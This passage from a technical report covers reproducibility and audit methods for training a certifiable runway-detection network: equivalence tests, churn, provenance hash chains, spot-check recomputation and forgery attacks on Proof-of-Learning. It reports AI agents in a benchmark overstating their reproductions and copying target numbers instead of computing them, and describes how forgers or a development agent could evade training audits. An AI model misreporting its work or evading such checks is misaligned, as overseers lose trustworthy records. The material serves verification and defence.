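The check is also stricter than necessary, since it rejects many correct kernels just because they add in a different order. Exact sums would solve this because, without rounding, every correct kernel gives the same bits in any order. A mismatch would then always mean an error, and the agent could reorder the additions freely. Exact summation is already practical for the 4-bit numbers in *CertiSum*, but it can still be very slow for longer formats. Rhyner and colleagues cite an exact method for 64-bit matrix multiplication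 that takes up to 16 times as long as the ordinary one.

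## Equivalent behaviour: statistical reproduction

Retraining a network on ordinary hardware usually gives different weights, but this may not matter if the new network behaves like the old one. A claim of statistical reproduction is meaningful only if the developers state which behaviour they are comparing, how large a difference they accept, and how often reruns must stay within that limit.

### What has to match, and how often

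If the seed is left open, a recipe doesn't determine a single model. It determines a probability distribution over models, and each training run draws one. Let M be a model drawn in this way. For each measure mⱼ, the developers set a reference value rⱼ and a tolerance τⱼ. The recipe is statistically reproducible with share p if

Pr( |mⱼ(M) − rⱼ| ≤ τⱼ for every j ) ≥ p

The developers have to settle everything in this expression before they start the reruns, including the code that computes the measures. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts answers from a language model's output, and the measured accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566 although the output was the same.

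The share of reruns that pass also depends on the reference value. The tolerance for the runway network is 0.2 percentage points, or two standard deviations across seeds. If the reference is the network's average miss rate of 2.0%, about 95% of reruns pass. If it is the result of one earlier run, which also varies, only 84% pass. If that earlier run was the best of 200, with a miss rate of 1.73%, only about one rerun in four passes. The average of several runs is therefore a much better reference than the score of the supplier's preferred network.

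### Why "no significant difference" is the wrong result to look for

Suppose a certification authority trains two networks from the supplier's recipe, compares them with two of the supplier's own, and finds no statistically significant difference. With so few networks, the two averages would have to differ by about 0.43 points to be significant in a standard t-test at the 5% level. If something had gone wrong and the authority's networks really missed 2.3% on average, the test would fail to detect it about six times in ten. Training fewer networks makes a significant difference harder to find, so a supplier can improve its chance of meeting this criterion by testing less.

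Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developers choose a margin δ and start from the assumption that the two true averages differ by at least that much. They accept equivalence only if the data rule out both a difference of +δ or more and a difference of −δ or less. This takes two one-sided tests, a method that drug regulators have long used to decide whether a generic drug matches the original. In practice, the developers compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between −δ and +δ. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate.)

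With n runs on each side, the interval for the runway network extends about t × 0.10 × √(2/n) points either way, where t comes from a statistical table and grows as n shrinks. With two runs each, that is 0.29 points, so the interval can't fit inside a margin of 0.2 points, even if the two averages are identical, unless the runs scatter less than usual. With five runs each, it is 0.12 points, so the test succeeds if the observed averages are within 0.08 points of each other. Identical recipes would meet that condition about four times in five.

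*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) calculates how many runs an equivalence test needs, following an inconclusive experiment by Knopov. The experiment compared two training methods with two runs each. Their scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show that the methods were equivalent. Given how much the runs varied, the test had only about a 3% chance of succeeding. It would have needed twelve runs per method for an 80% chance, even if the methods were exactly equal.

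Knopov and Shvai also separate the variation between runs from the variation caused by a limited number of test items. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a public data set that gives an idea of the size of this sampling variation for runways. It has generated pictures of about 980 runways at 260 airports, with 30 planned per runway from each of five image sources, and reserves half the airports for testing. A test set built to that plan from one source would have about 490 runways and 14,700 pictures. If each retrained network were tested on a fresh sample of that size, sampling alone would make the miss rate vary by √(0.02 × 0.98 / 14,700), or 0.12 points, which is more than the 0.10 points that the developers observe in total.

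There is no contradiction, because all the networks are tested on the same pictures and mostly do poorly on the same ones. Knopov and Shvai found the same pattern in real collections of retrained models. The scatter among reruns therefore measures only how much training varies on these particular pictures. However many times the supplier retrains the network, the results will not show how it would perform at airports outside the test set.

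### How many reruns are enough

An equivalence test compares averages, but an aircraft carries one network, so the definition above is about the share of individual reruns that pass. The simplest way to estimate that share is to count. If a rerun fails with probability q, then n reruns all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

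q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Reruns, all within tolerance | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Even after ten successes out of ten, one run in four could still fail. To allow for one failure and still show a failure rate below 5%, the supplier needs 93 runs. It has to choose that plan at the outset, because a supplier that starts with 59 runs and adds more whenever one fails will eventually pass with a worse recipe.

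At 40 minutes per run, 59 runs of the runway recipe take about 39 hours on one GPU, which is feasible. With a tolerance of 0.2 points either way, 4.6% of reruns fall outside it, so the recipe meets a 95% requirement, but the chance that all 59 runs pass is only about 6%. With a tolerance of 0.3 points, or three standard deviations, that chance is 85%. The supplier therefore needs a recipe that comfortably exceeds the requirement. If 0.3 points is too wide for the safety analysis, the supplier has to reduce the seed variance or agree on a smaller required share of runs within tolerance; it shouldn't widen the tolerance to fit the results. Since EASA leaves the run count to the applicant, the supplier could propose these numbers as evidence for LM-07-SL and LM-11.

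Such advance commitments are rare outside regulated industries. Singh audited 16 published claims that a language model compressed to fewer bits per weight was as good as its original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance.

### How large seed variance is

How much results vary depends heavily on what the developers measure, even within a single set of runs, so a recipe can be reproducible on one measure but not another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs, differing only in their seed, that adapted a language model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Their accuracy spanned 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the project tried. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length.

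Accuracy can stay fairly steady across seeds while recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds, varies widely. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten seeds of a small text classifier gave an accuracy of 0.510 on one data set, with a standard deviation of 0.022, and a recall of 0.590, with a standard deviation of 0.256. This can happen because a drop in missed cases can be offset by a rise in false alarms, and vice versa. The same can happen with a runway network, so the supplier should set separate tolerances for missed runways and for runways reported where there are none.

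Pretraining looks more stable on average. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, adding enough new seeds to reach ten runs per size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the loss jumped during training and the resulting models were clearly worse. At three billion weights, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds. Yet the measured benefit of the method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either that the method helped or that it hurt.

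When a training run is repeated with the same seed, only uncontrolled hardware and software effects can change the result. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) describes eight such repeats of language-model pretraining, in which the final loss differed from the original by at most 0.0029. This small difference is reassuring, but it does not measure how much the loss varies between seeds, and a developer who reports it as seed variance will make the recipe look more stable than it is.

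### Equal scores, different runways

Models can also behave differently when their average scores agree. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same image classifier 50 times with different seeds. On the standard test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on the standard images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

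They found something similar in ten models for detecting eye disease, which differed only in the random start of the last training phase. The models' performance varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The supplier of a runway network would face the same risk if an airline fitted a different camera.

Even on ordinary test data, models with similar scores make different mistakes. Engineers call the share of predictions that change after retraining "churn", while fairness researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity", according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026). In PolyPythias, agreement between the answers of models trained with two different seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of four-option questions, a kappa of 0.5 means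 they give the same answer on about 63% of them. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that some patients get a prediction that depends on the random seed rather than on anything meaningful in the data.

For the runway network, suppose the developers train two networks that differ only in seed and test both on the 14,700 pictures.

| Test pictures | Missed by network A | Missed by network B |
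|---|---|---|
| 4 runways with worn markings (120 pictures) | 120 | 0 |
| 4 runways surrounded by pale sand (120 pictures) | 0 | 120 |
| All other runways (14,460 pictures) | 174 | 174 |
| Total | 294 (2.0%) | 294 (2.0%) |

The miss rates are identical, so network B is a perfect reproduction of network A by that measure. But an airline that flies to one of the four sandy airports would have a working system with A and a useless one with B. To detect this difference, the supplier also has to measure misses on individual runways. It could require, for example, that a network miss no more than five of the 30 pictures of any runway. Both networks in the table fail this test badly, whereas a network whose misses were scattered at random would fail it only about once in 80 cases.

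The supplier can also report churn next to the miss rate. If two networks have miss rates e₁ and e₂, the share c of pictures that exactly one of them misses satisfies

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ c ≤ e₁ + e₂

In the example, c is 240/14,700, or 1.6%, although the difference in miss rates is zero. Singh found such cancellation throughout the public record of compressed models. Across 1,707 comparisons, churn was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, the two still differed on individual items.

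Churn also determines how many pictures an equivalence test between two particular networks needs, roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × c / δ²

for an 80% chance of success if their true miss rates are equal. With c at 1.6% and δ at 0.2 points, that is about 34,000 pictures. (Singh's own formula has 0.842 in place of 1.282. This gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but both together only about 60%, so the item counts in that paper are somewhat too low.) The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent. Here all the disagreement is on eight runways, so the supplier needs more runways rather than more pictures of the same ones.

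The inequality means that two networks that each misclassify 2.0% of the pictures can disagree on at most 4.0% of them, so churn is limited when networks are accurate. Many of the high churn figures come from harder problems. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained classifiers on nine chemistry data sets and found that accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points between two retrainings, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the predictions changed. Those classifiers were wrong on 13% to 28% of molecules, and each retraining also used a different random resample of the training data. In criminal justice, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many equally good models make mostly the same predictions.

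Developers can also reduce churn by bagging, which means training several networks on different resamples of the data and averaging their predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka did this with five networks and cut churn by 40% to 54% without losing accuracy. Averaging networks that differed only in their random start did not help consistently, because the data were the main source of variation. For the runway supplier, bagging would mean running five networks on the flight computer. Retraining the model just once more takes less computation and can help detect which predictions are likely to change. When Prastalo and Jablonka sorted the test items by how much the retrained model's prediction differed, the top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the changes. An engineer could start by checking the runways where the two networks' predictions differ most.

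### Algorithms that are replicable by design

Computer scientists have also studied whether a learning algorithm can guarantee the same result in advance. The formal definition comes from Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*. Let S and S′ be two independent samples from the same source, and let r be the algorithm's internal random choices. The algorithm A is replicable with parameter ρ if, whatever the source,

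Pr( A(S; r) = A(S′; r) ) ≥ 1 − ρ

Impagliazzo and colleagues originally wrote "reproducible" and later switched to "replicable" to match the ACM's usage. Their definition compares two runs that share their randomness but use fresh data, whereas a statistical rerun keeps the data and changes the seed. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out that sharing the randomness is easy in practice because two teams only have to share a seed.

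A small example shows why the seed matters. Two teams use separate samples to estimate what share of landings take place at dusk, and get 24.93% and 25.07%. Rounded to the nearest whole per cent, both estimates are 25%. But if the estimates had been 24.43% and 24.57%, rounding would have increased the disagreement, giving 24% and 25%. So the teams use the shared seed to shift the rounding grid by the same random amount. They now disagree only if a rounding boundary falls between their estimates. Because the estimates are 0.14 percentage points apart and the boundaries are 1 point apart, the probability of this is 14%, wherever the true value lies.

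To lower that probability to 1% on the same grid, they need estimates 14 times closer together, which takes about 200 times as much data because the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In general, replicability multiplies the data requirement for such estimates by about 1/ρ², and Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. They also gave replicable algorithms for finding medians and frequent items, and for learning to separate two classes with a flat boundary. The last of these already needs a lot of data. According to their bound, halving the gap between the classes multiplies the requirement by about 350.

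The strict definition of replicability is too strong for deep networks. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) cites an earlier proof that no replicable algorithm can learn even a simple threshold, a rule that outputs yes whenever a number exceeds some cut-off. Neural networks can represent such rules, so no training method can be strictly replicable for everything a network might have to learn.

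Hopkins and colleagues therefore propose weaker versions. One guarantees a limit on churn by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, two runs disagree on at most a small share γ of inputs. They show how to convert any ordinary learning algorithm into one with this property by running it about 1/ρ² times, or roughly 400 times for a ρ of 5%. The data requirement still grows at least in proportion to d/α², where d is the complexity of the model family and α is the extra error that the developers accept. With d at one million and α at one percentage point, that is already ten billion pictures. The result also assumes an algorithm that provably comes close to the best model in its family, which ordinary training of deep networks does not guarantee.

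In another version, the two teams share a pool of unlabelled pictures and do get identical outputs, but the number of labelled pictures they need grows with d², which would be at least a trillion. Theorists are still working out the minimum number of examples needed even in simpler settings. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) proves the first lower bound specific to replicable learning from a finite set of rules that includes a perfect one. A supplier can borrow ideas from this work, such as combining many runs, but it can't yet cite a theorem about its network.

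### The same conclusion from independently written code

All these reruns use the supplier's code, so they share its bugs. If the script that splits the data wrongly puts pictures of the same runway in both the training set and the test set, every rerun will repeat the fault and confirm the 2.0% miss rate. Bougacha and colleagues divided their data by airport to prevent this overlap. A second team that writes its own code from the instruction "reserve half the airports for testing" would probably split the data correctly, find a miss rate of, say, 3.5%, and investigate the difference.

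Writing everything twice used to take too much work for most projects, but agents could greatly reduce that work. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents reproduce published results. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed in advance one result to reproduce from each, a tolerance and a GPU-time budget. Four agents each tried every paper once. Another language model then graded the attempts using the logs and outputs rather than the agents' own reports.

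| What the paper's authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the released material | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | Train the model again | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the description | 15% |

Only the last row tests independently written code. That test is also stricter than statistical reproduction requires, because the agent had to match a number, not just reach the same conclusion. The rates probably understate what agents can do now, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. For comparison, they cite Raff's 2019 effort, which reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code, though the papers and conditions were different.

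Many of the failures were avoidable. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their GPU budget. The agents also misjudged their own success. One claimed 43 reproductions, of which the grader confirmed 10, while another claimed 19 and had achieved 27.

In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or drew an unlucky seed, because they had only one run of each agent on each paper and no human reproduction to compare it with. Many of these cases might have been easy to resolve if the original papers had reported the variance across seeds and the agents had spent their unused budget on two or three more seeds.

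At such success rates, a match is much more informative than a failure. Suppose an agent reproduces 15% of sound results and, by luck, 1% of unsound ones. A match then raises the odds that the result is sound 15-fold, while a failure lowers them by only about 14% (0.85/0.99 ≈ 0.86). A supplier that uses an agent as its second team should also hide the expected miss rate from it. In *RECLAIM* the agents knew the target number, and in nine attempts they simply repeated a number that came with the released material.

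### When the developers can afford only one run

The rerun counts above do not help the developer of a frontier language model, who pretrains it only once. The distribution of models that the same recipe could produce still matters, because it determines whether this model is typical and whether a successor from that recipe would be as safe. Developers therefore use substitutes for reruns to learn about the distribution.

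One option is to rerun the recipe at a smaller scale. The *PolyPythias* results support this up to a point, since training followed similar phases at all five sizes, but both bad runs occurred at the largest size. A developer who had trained only the four smaller sizes would have seen 40 good runs out of 40 and, by the formula above, put the failure rate below about 7%. At the largest size, two of ten runs went wrong. This could be chance, but if size made no difference, both bad runs would be among the ten largest only about one time in 27.

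Small models also can't show variation in abilities they don't have. On several of the harder tests in *PolyPythias*, none of the models scored better than guessing, so the results can't be used to estimate how much a capable model's score would depend on the seed. A small rerun also usually leaves out the hardware failures and engineers' interventions that are part of a large run.

Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted statistical models to summary figures about the weights, such as their average size, as these changed during training. Statistical models fitted to the runs with 31 to 160 million weights could pick out the two bad runs at 410 million. A developer might use the same method to check whether a single large run looks abnormal. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to work reliably, so it would save little computing time, and ten runs at the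 largest size are weak evidence that it works.

Developers can also repeat only the fine-tuning, the shorter phase that adapts a pretrained model to its task, starting from the same checkpoint each time. This takes far less compute, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which reports a 7.7-point spread, recommends doing it before testing any changes to the recipe. But these repeats don't capture any variation from pretraining.

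D'Amour and colleagues provide data on how much that is. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints 20 times for two tasks. For each measure they report an F statistic, which compares the variation between checkpoints with the variation within them. With 20 runs per checkpoint,

F ≈ 1 + 20 × (pretraining variance / fine-tuning variance)

F was 49 for accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to, so pretraining accounted for about 70% of the total variance in that measure. For accuracy at judging whether two sentences are similar, F was 5.7 and the share was about 19%. The share was between 25% and 30% for two measures of how strongly the models relied on gender stereotypes. Five checkpoints allow only rough estimates, but a developer who had repeated only the fine-tuning would have missed most of the variance in pronoun accuracy and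 a modest part of it in the other measures, without knowing whether the missing part was large or modest for any given measure.

*Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) measures variation from both fine-tuning and pretraining in models of genetic sequences. It uses three fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint, then three separate pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once. A developer who can run only one set should choose the second, because it includes both kinds of variation.

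A supplier that starts from somebody else's pretrained model is in a better position. If the runway network begins as a public image model, the supplier can archive that checkpoint as a configuration item and declare it as an input to the recipe. Repeating the fine-tuning 59 times then tests the whole recipe as declared, but not the checkpoint itself. If the public model handles pictures of wet concrete badly, all 59 networks may inherit the weakness and still produce perfectly matching results.

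## Checking a run from its records: provenance and partial recomputation

If a developer kept the right records, an outsider can check where a large model came from with a fraction of the computation used to train it. This helps when the developer pretrains the model only once and so can't prove its origin by training it again. Training is a long sequence of small steps, each of which needs only the state left by the previous step and one batch of data, so the checker can pick a step, recompute it and compare the result with the record. The method also suits smaller models when the checker has little computing power, as a certification authority might, or when a supplier pays a contractor to do the training.

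### Building a provenance record

The harness that trains the runway network could build the record in five stages:

1. Before training starts, the harness hashes every declared input: the data set, code, container image, settings, seed, driver version and GPU model. It combines these into a single hash, c₀, which identifies the recipe.
2. It divides the run into segments of, say, 50 steps and saves a checkpoint at the end of each.
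3. It links each checkpoint to the one before by computing cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Sᵢ) ‖ H(Bᵢ)), where H is the hash function, Sᵢ is the saved state and Bᵢ is the list of batches in the segment.
4. It signs each cᵢ with a private key and sends it to a machine that the agent cannot write to.
5. After the last segment, it hashes the final weights file and signs a closing entry, which seals the record.

Each checkpoint has to include everything a crashed job needs to resume exactly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds the position in the learning-rate schedule. If the runway network has 25 million weights and is trained with a common optimiser that stores two more numbers for each weight, a checkpoint takes up about 300 megabytes, and 1,000 of them take up about 300 gigabytes.

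Since every entry contains the previous entry's hash, nobody can change an early checkpoint without changing all the later entries. This doesn't stop someone who holds the signing key from replacing the whole chain, because hashing and signing 1,000 invented checkpoints takes minutes. The supplier should therefore send at least the closing hash to an outside recipient, such as the authority or a public log, as soon as the run ends. The key also has to stay out of the agent's workspace.

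Hashing slows training more when there is more data to hash. In Xia and colleagues' tests, where training changed only a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, hashing added at most 0.74% to the step time. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the full state of their language model after every step, which took about 6 of every 28 seconds. They expect to eliminate most of that time by hashing on the GPU instead of first copying the state to the host computer.

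### SLSA, in-toto and model signing

Software companies already have formats for such records, partly because attackers have tampered with build servers. In the in-toto framework, the project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a list of the files that went in and came out, with their hashes, and a verifier checks that the output of one step is the input of the next. For the runway network, the steps might be splitting the data, training, testing and converting the weights for the flight computer. If the agent changed some labels after the split, the hashes would no longer match. These records could also serve as evidence for EASA's DM-07-4, which requires developers to trace each data set back to its source.

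SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far one can trust the record of a build. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the code it runs. If training counts as the build, a supplier that uses a development agent needs level 3, because the agent writes the training script and a script with access to the key could sign a false record. But even at level 3, the list of dependencies need only be best-effort, so an authentic record may be incomplete, and SLSA doesn't require that anyone be able to repeat the build.

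The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a model-signing tool that hashes every file of a model and signs the list of hashes. An avionics technician can use the signature to check that the weights being installed are the ones the supplier released. The signature contains no information about the training, and a supplier can sign a model that has a backdoor. It is more useful when the same hash appears in the closing entry of a training record.

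### What hardware attestation adds

All these signatures come from software under the supplier's control. With hardware attestation, the processor signs a report using a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The report contains hashes of the software the chip loaded into a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. A checker who doesn't trust the supplier's administrators can still learn that a genuine chip loaded that software.

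Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out that running inside the protected area slows training and that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. If the protected software runs whatever script the agent gives it, the report must also include the script's hash, because identifying the software alone doesn't show which script ran.

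### Recomputing part of the run

A valid hash shows that a file has not changed since someone hashed it. Neither the hash nor a plausible training log shows that training produced the file. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, simulated a cheat who trained for part of a run and filled in the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. Given one honest log and one partly invented log, the three anomaly detectors they tried rated the invented one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

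The checker therefore has to recompute something. They choose some segments at random, load the checkpoint at the start of each, rerun its steps on the recorded batches and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If a run has N segments, k of them are false and the checker reruns s, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a run with 1,000 segments, this gives:

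| False segments | Chance of detection with 100 checked | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

Checking 100 segments takes about a tenth of the compute of a full rerun. That is more than enough to catch a fault that affects the whole run, such as a library that updated automatically before training began, because every segment will fail to match. It is also enough to catch a contractor who skips a large part of the work to save money.

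A single false segment is hard to find. Xia and colleagues explain that later steps can be computed correctly from a corrupted state, so they pass when someone reruns them. Suppose a contractor has hidden the twenty poisoned pictures in the runway data. If training makes 50 passes over the data, the pictures affect at least 50 segments, and a checker who reruns 100 will almost certainly notice. If the contractor uses them in only one segment, the checker has a 10% chance of noticing. Partial recomputation is weakest against small, deliberate changes, the kind a full bitwise rerun is best at finding.

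The developer must also not know which segments will be checked until the record is sealed. Xia and colleagues propose choosing them by combining the hash of the sealed record with a value from a public source that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, though their prototype used random numbers generated locally after sealing. Nguyen and colleagues considered drawing segments after each pass over the data, so that the developer could delete the other checkpoints and cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But once the developer has seen all the planned draws, they know that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, so that the developer cannot predict future draws from past ones.

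A checker might do better by concentrating on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved. They tested the ranking by altering five steps in each of six 200-step runs, quadrupling the learning rate in three runs and skipping the update in the other three. The top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of the 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the ranking cut the number of steps to check from 37 to 12 for the changed learning rate, and the audit took about half as long. For skipped updates, it raised the number from 37 to 46, and the audit took 38% longer. Xia and colleagues needed to know which steps were false to calculate these numbers, so a real auditor couldn't count on the savings. A dishonest developer can also smooth the statistics behind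 the ranking, because the developer reports them.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early scheme for checking a run from its records, designed to prove who had trained a model. The owner saves checkpoints during training, along with the order of the data and a signature of each batch. A verifier then reruns the stretches of training where the weights changed most and accepts the proof if each result is close enough to the saved checkpoint.

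Recomputed weights had to be accepted as "close enough" because ordinary GPU arithmetic doesn't give the same bits each time. Jia and colleagues measured the resulting error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained networks. For a small image network, the error was about 0.001 after one step. After a complete run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, it was about 0.96, so the rerun ended nearly as far from the original as an independently trained network would. A tolerance on weights is therefore meaningful only over short stretches of training.

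Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. Zhang and colleagues then published forgeries that were supposed to take less. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that those forgeries either could not be reproduced or worked only with lax settings, such as a 10% tolerance after 100 steps. But their own forgeries worked with every setting they tried and took much less computation. One weakness was the rule of checking the largest movements, because a forger who knows the rule can control which stretches of training the verifier checks. The other was the tolerance, which Fang and colleagues concluded nobody could set optimally without a much better understanding of how hardware noise affects training.

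### Too tight or too loose

*Hawkeye* (2026) was motivated by the situation in which an auditor recomputes a GPU calculation on a CPU. The auditor may get different bits even if the original calculation was correct, and then has to decide how large a difference to accept.

Suppose an auditor reruns honest segments and gets weights that differ from the recorded ones by an average of 4% of the distance the weights moved during the segment, with a standard deviation of one percentage point (invented numbers). With a tolerance of 5%, about one honest segment in six fails, so an auditor who checks 100 segments and rejects a run if any of them fails will reject practically every honest run. To accept 95% of honest runs, the auditor must reject no more than about one honest segment in 2,000, which requires a tolerance of about 7.3% if the errors follow a normal distribution. Checking more segments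 requires a wider tolerance to keep the same acceptance rate.

A forger can exploit the extra room. Suppose they push the weights by 2% of the movement in every segment, always in the same direction. With millions of weights, the push will be almost exactly at right angles to the rounding error, so the average total error is only about √(4² + 2²), or 4.5%. The chance that the auditor rejects the run rises from 5% to about 12%. Unless training undoes them, the pushes over 1,000 segments add up to the movement of 20 segments, in a direction the forger chose.

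Nguyen and colleagues encountered both problems in one experiment. They set the tolerance for each image network at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest reruns. Because GPU convolutions are noisy, these tolerances ranged from 5% to 84% of a segment's movement. The spot-check still rejected about 3% of honest runs. It also accepted a segment in which only the first 35 of 50 steps were genuine, because the 58% error was below the 65% tolerance for that case.

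Shorter segments reduce the error but require more checkpoints and more hashing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system that uses an enclave to help audit fine-tuning, found that the error grew with the length of the recomputed stretch. The error stayed small enough for a useful check in 16-bit training, but not for the outputs of finished models in the same format, where the tolerance left a gap that an attacker could use.

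### Methods that need no tolerance

If the trainer and the auditor get exactly the same bits, they can compare hashes, which leaves no error tolerance for a forger to exploit. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this on three types of NVIDIA GPU by recording how the trainer rounds. The trainer calculates each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to 32 bits, which normally removes the differences between GPUs. Occasionally, two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore logs the rounding direction whenever a value is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

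Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with this method, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The size of the logs was a bigger problem. An image network with 23 million weights needed 96 megabytes of logs per step even after compression, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes. The auditor used only about 25 of the logged decisions in each step, but nobody knew in advance which ones. A dishonest trainer could also try different rounding decisions and keep the version it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

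*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of the additions, with an early version of the library that Donaghy and colleagues later used. Its main contribution is a way to settle disputes between two parties that train the same model. If their final hashes differ, a referee asks each for the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints and finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Both parties rerun only the stretch between that checkpoint and the previous one, with 20 new checkpoints, and repeat this until the referee finds the first step that differs. The reruns take each party just over 5% of the original computation (about 1/20 + 1/400 + …). The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that.

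This method would suit certification well. The supplier and an independent laboratory could both train the final network, and if their results differed, an authority with one modest computer could determine which of them had made the mistake. The method guarantees the right result if at least one of the two is honest. But if both make the same error, perhaps because they rent machines from the same company, their hashes agree and no dispute arises.

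| Method | Where a checker can rerun a step | Extra cost for the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Any of the three NVIDIA GPU types tested | 20% to 40% more time, plus the rounding logs |
| Arun and colleagues | Different NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time, in 32-bit arithmetic | For a model with about a billion weights, 67% more time on a fast GPU and 374% on a slow one |
| Xia and colleagues | The same type of GPU with the same software | For a model with seven billion weights, 13.4% to 49.9% more time |

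Xia and colleagues limit their method to matching hardware, which keeps its overhead fairly low. Nearly all of that overhead comes from deterministic kernels rather than record keeping. They replayed 2,100 steps of models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. To test the whole procedure, they planted two false reports and a skipped update in a run of 100 steps. The random audit found one of the false reports at its eighth target, where the log gave the size of the weight update as zero but the recomputed value was about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. It stopped there, before reaching the skipped update, which a separate targeted check found.

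Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check their language model's training together, each verifying a few steps. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The run had roughly 85,000 steps of 4.7 million tokens (pieces of text) each. Based on their speed figures, a single data-centre GPU would need about 15 minutes per step. If volunteers chose steps at random, 85,000 checks would leave about 37% of the steps unchecked, so someone should assign the steps. If honest volunteers checked every step and required exact matches, they would detect a change to even a single step.

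In principle, a developer could avoid all recomputation with a cryptographic proof that each training step was correct. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that was tested on an image network with 10 million weights and took 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about five months.

### Hatta's seven requirements

In June 2026, Hatta proposed a standard for reproducible builds of AI systems, aimed at future systems that can improve themselves. Much of the standard also applies to an ordinary model developed by an agent.

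| Requirement | Content | Practical for the runway supplier? |
|---|---|---|
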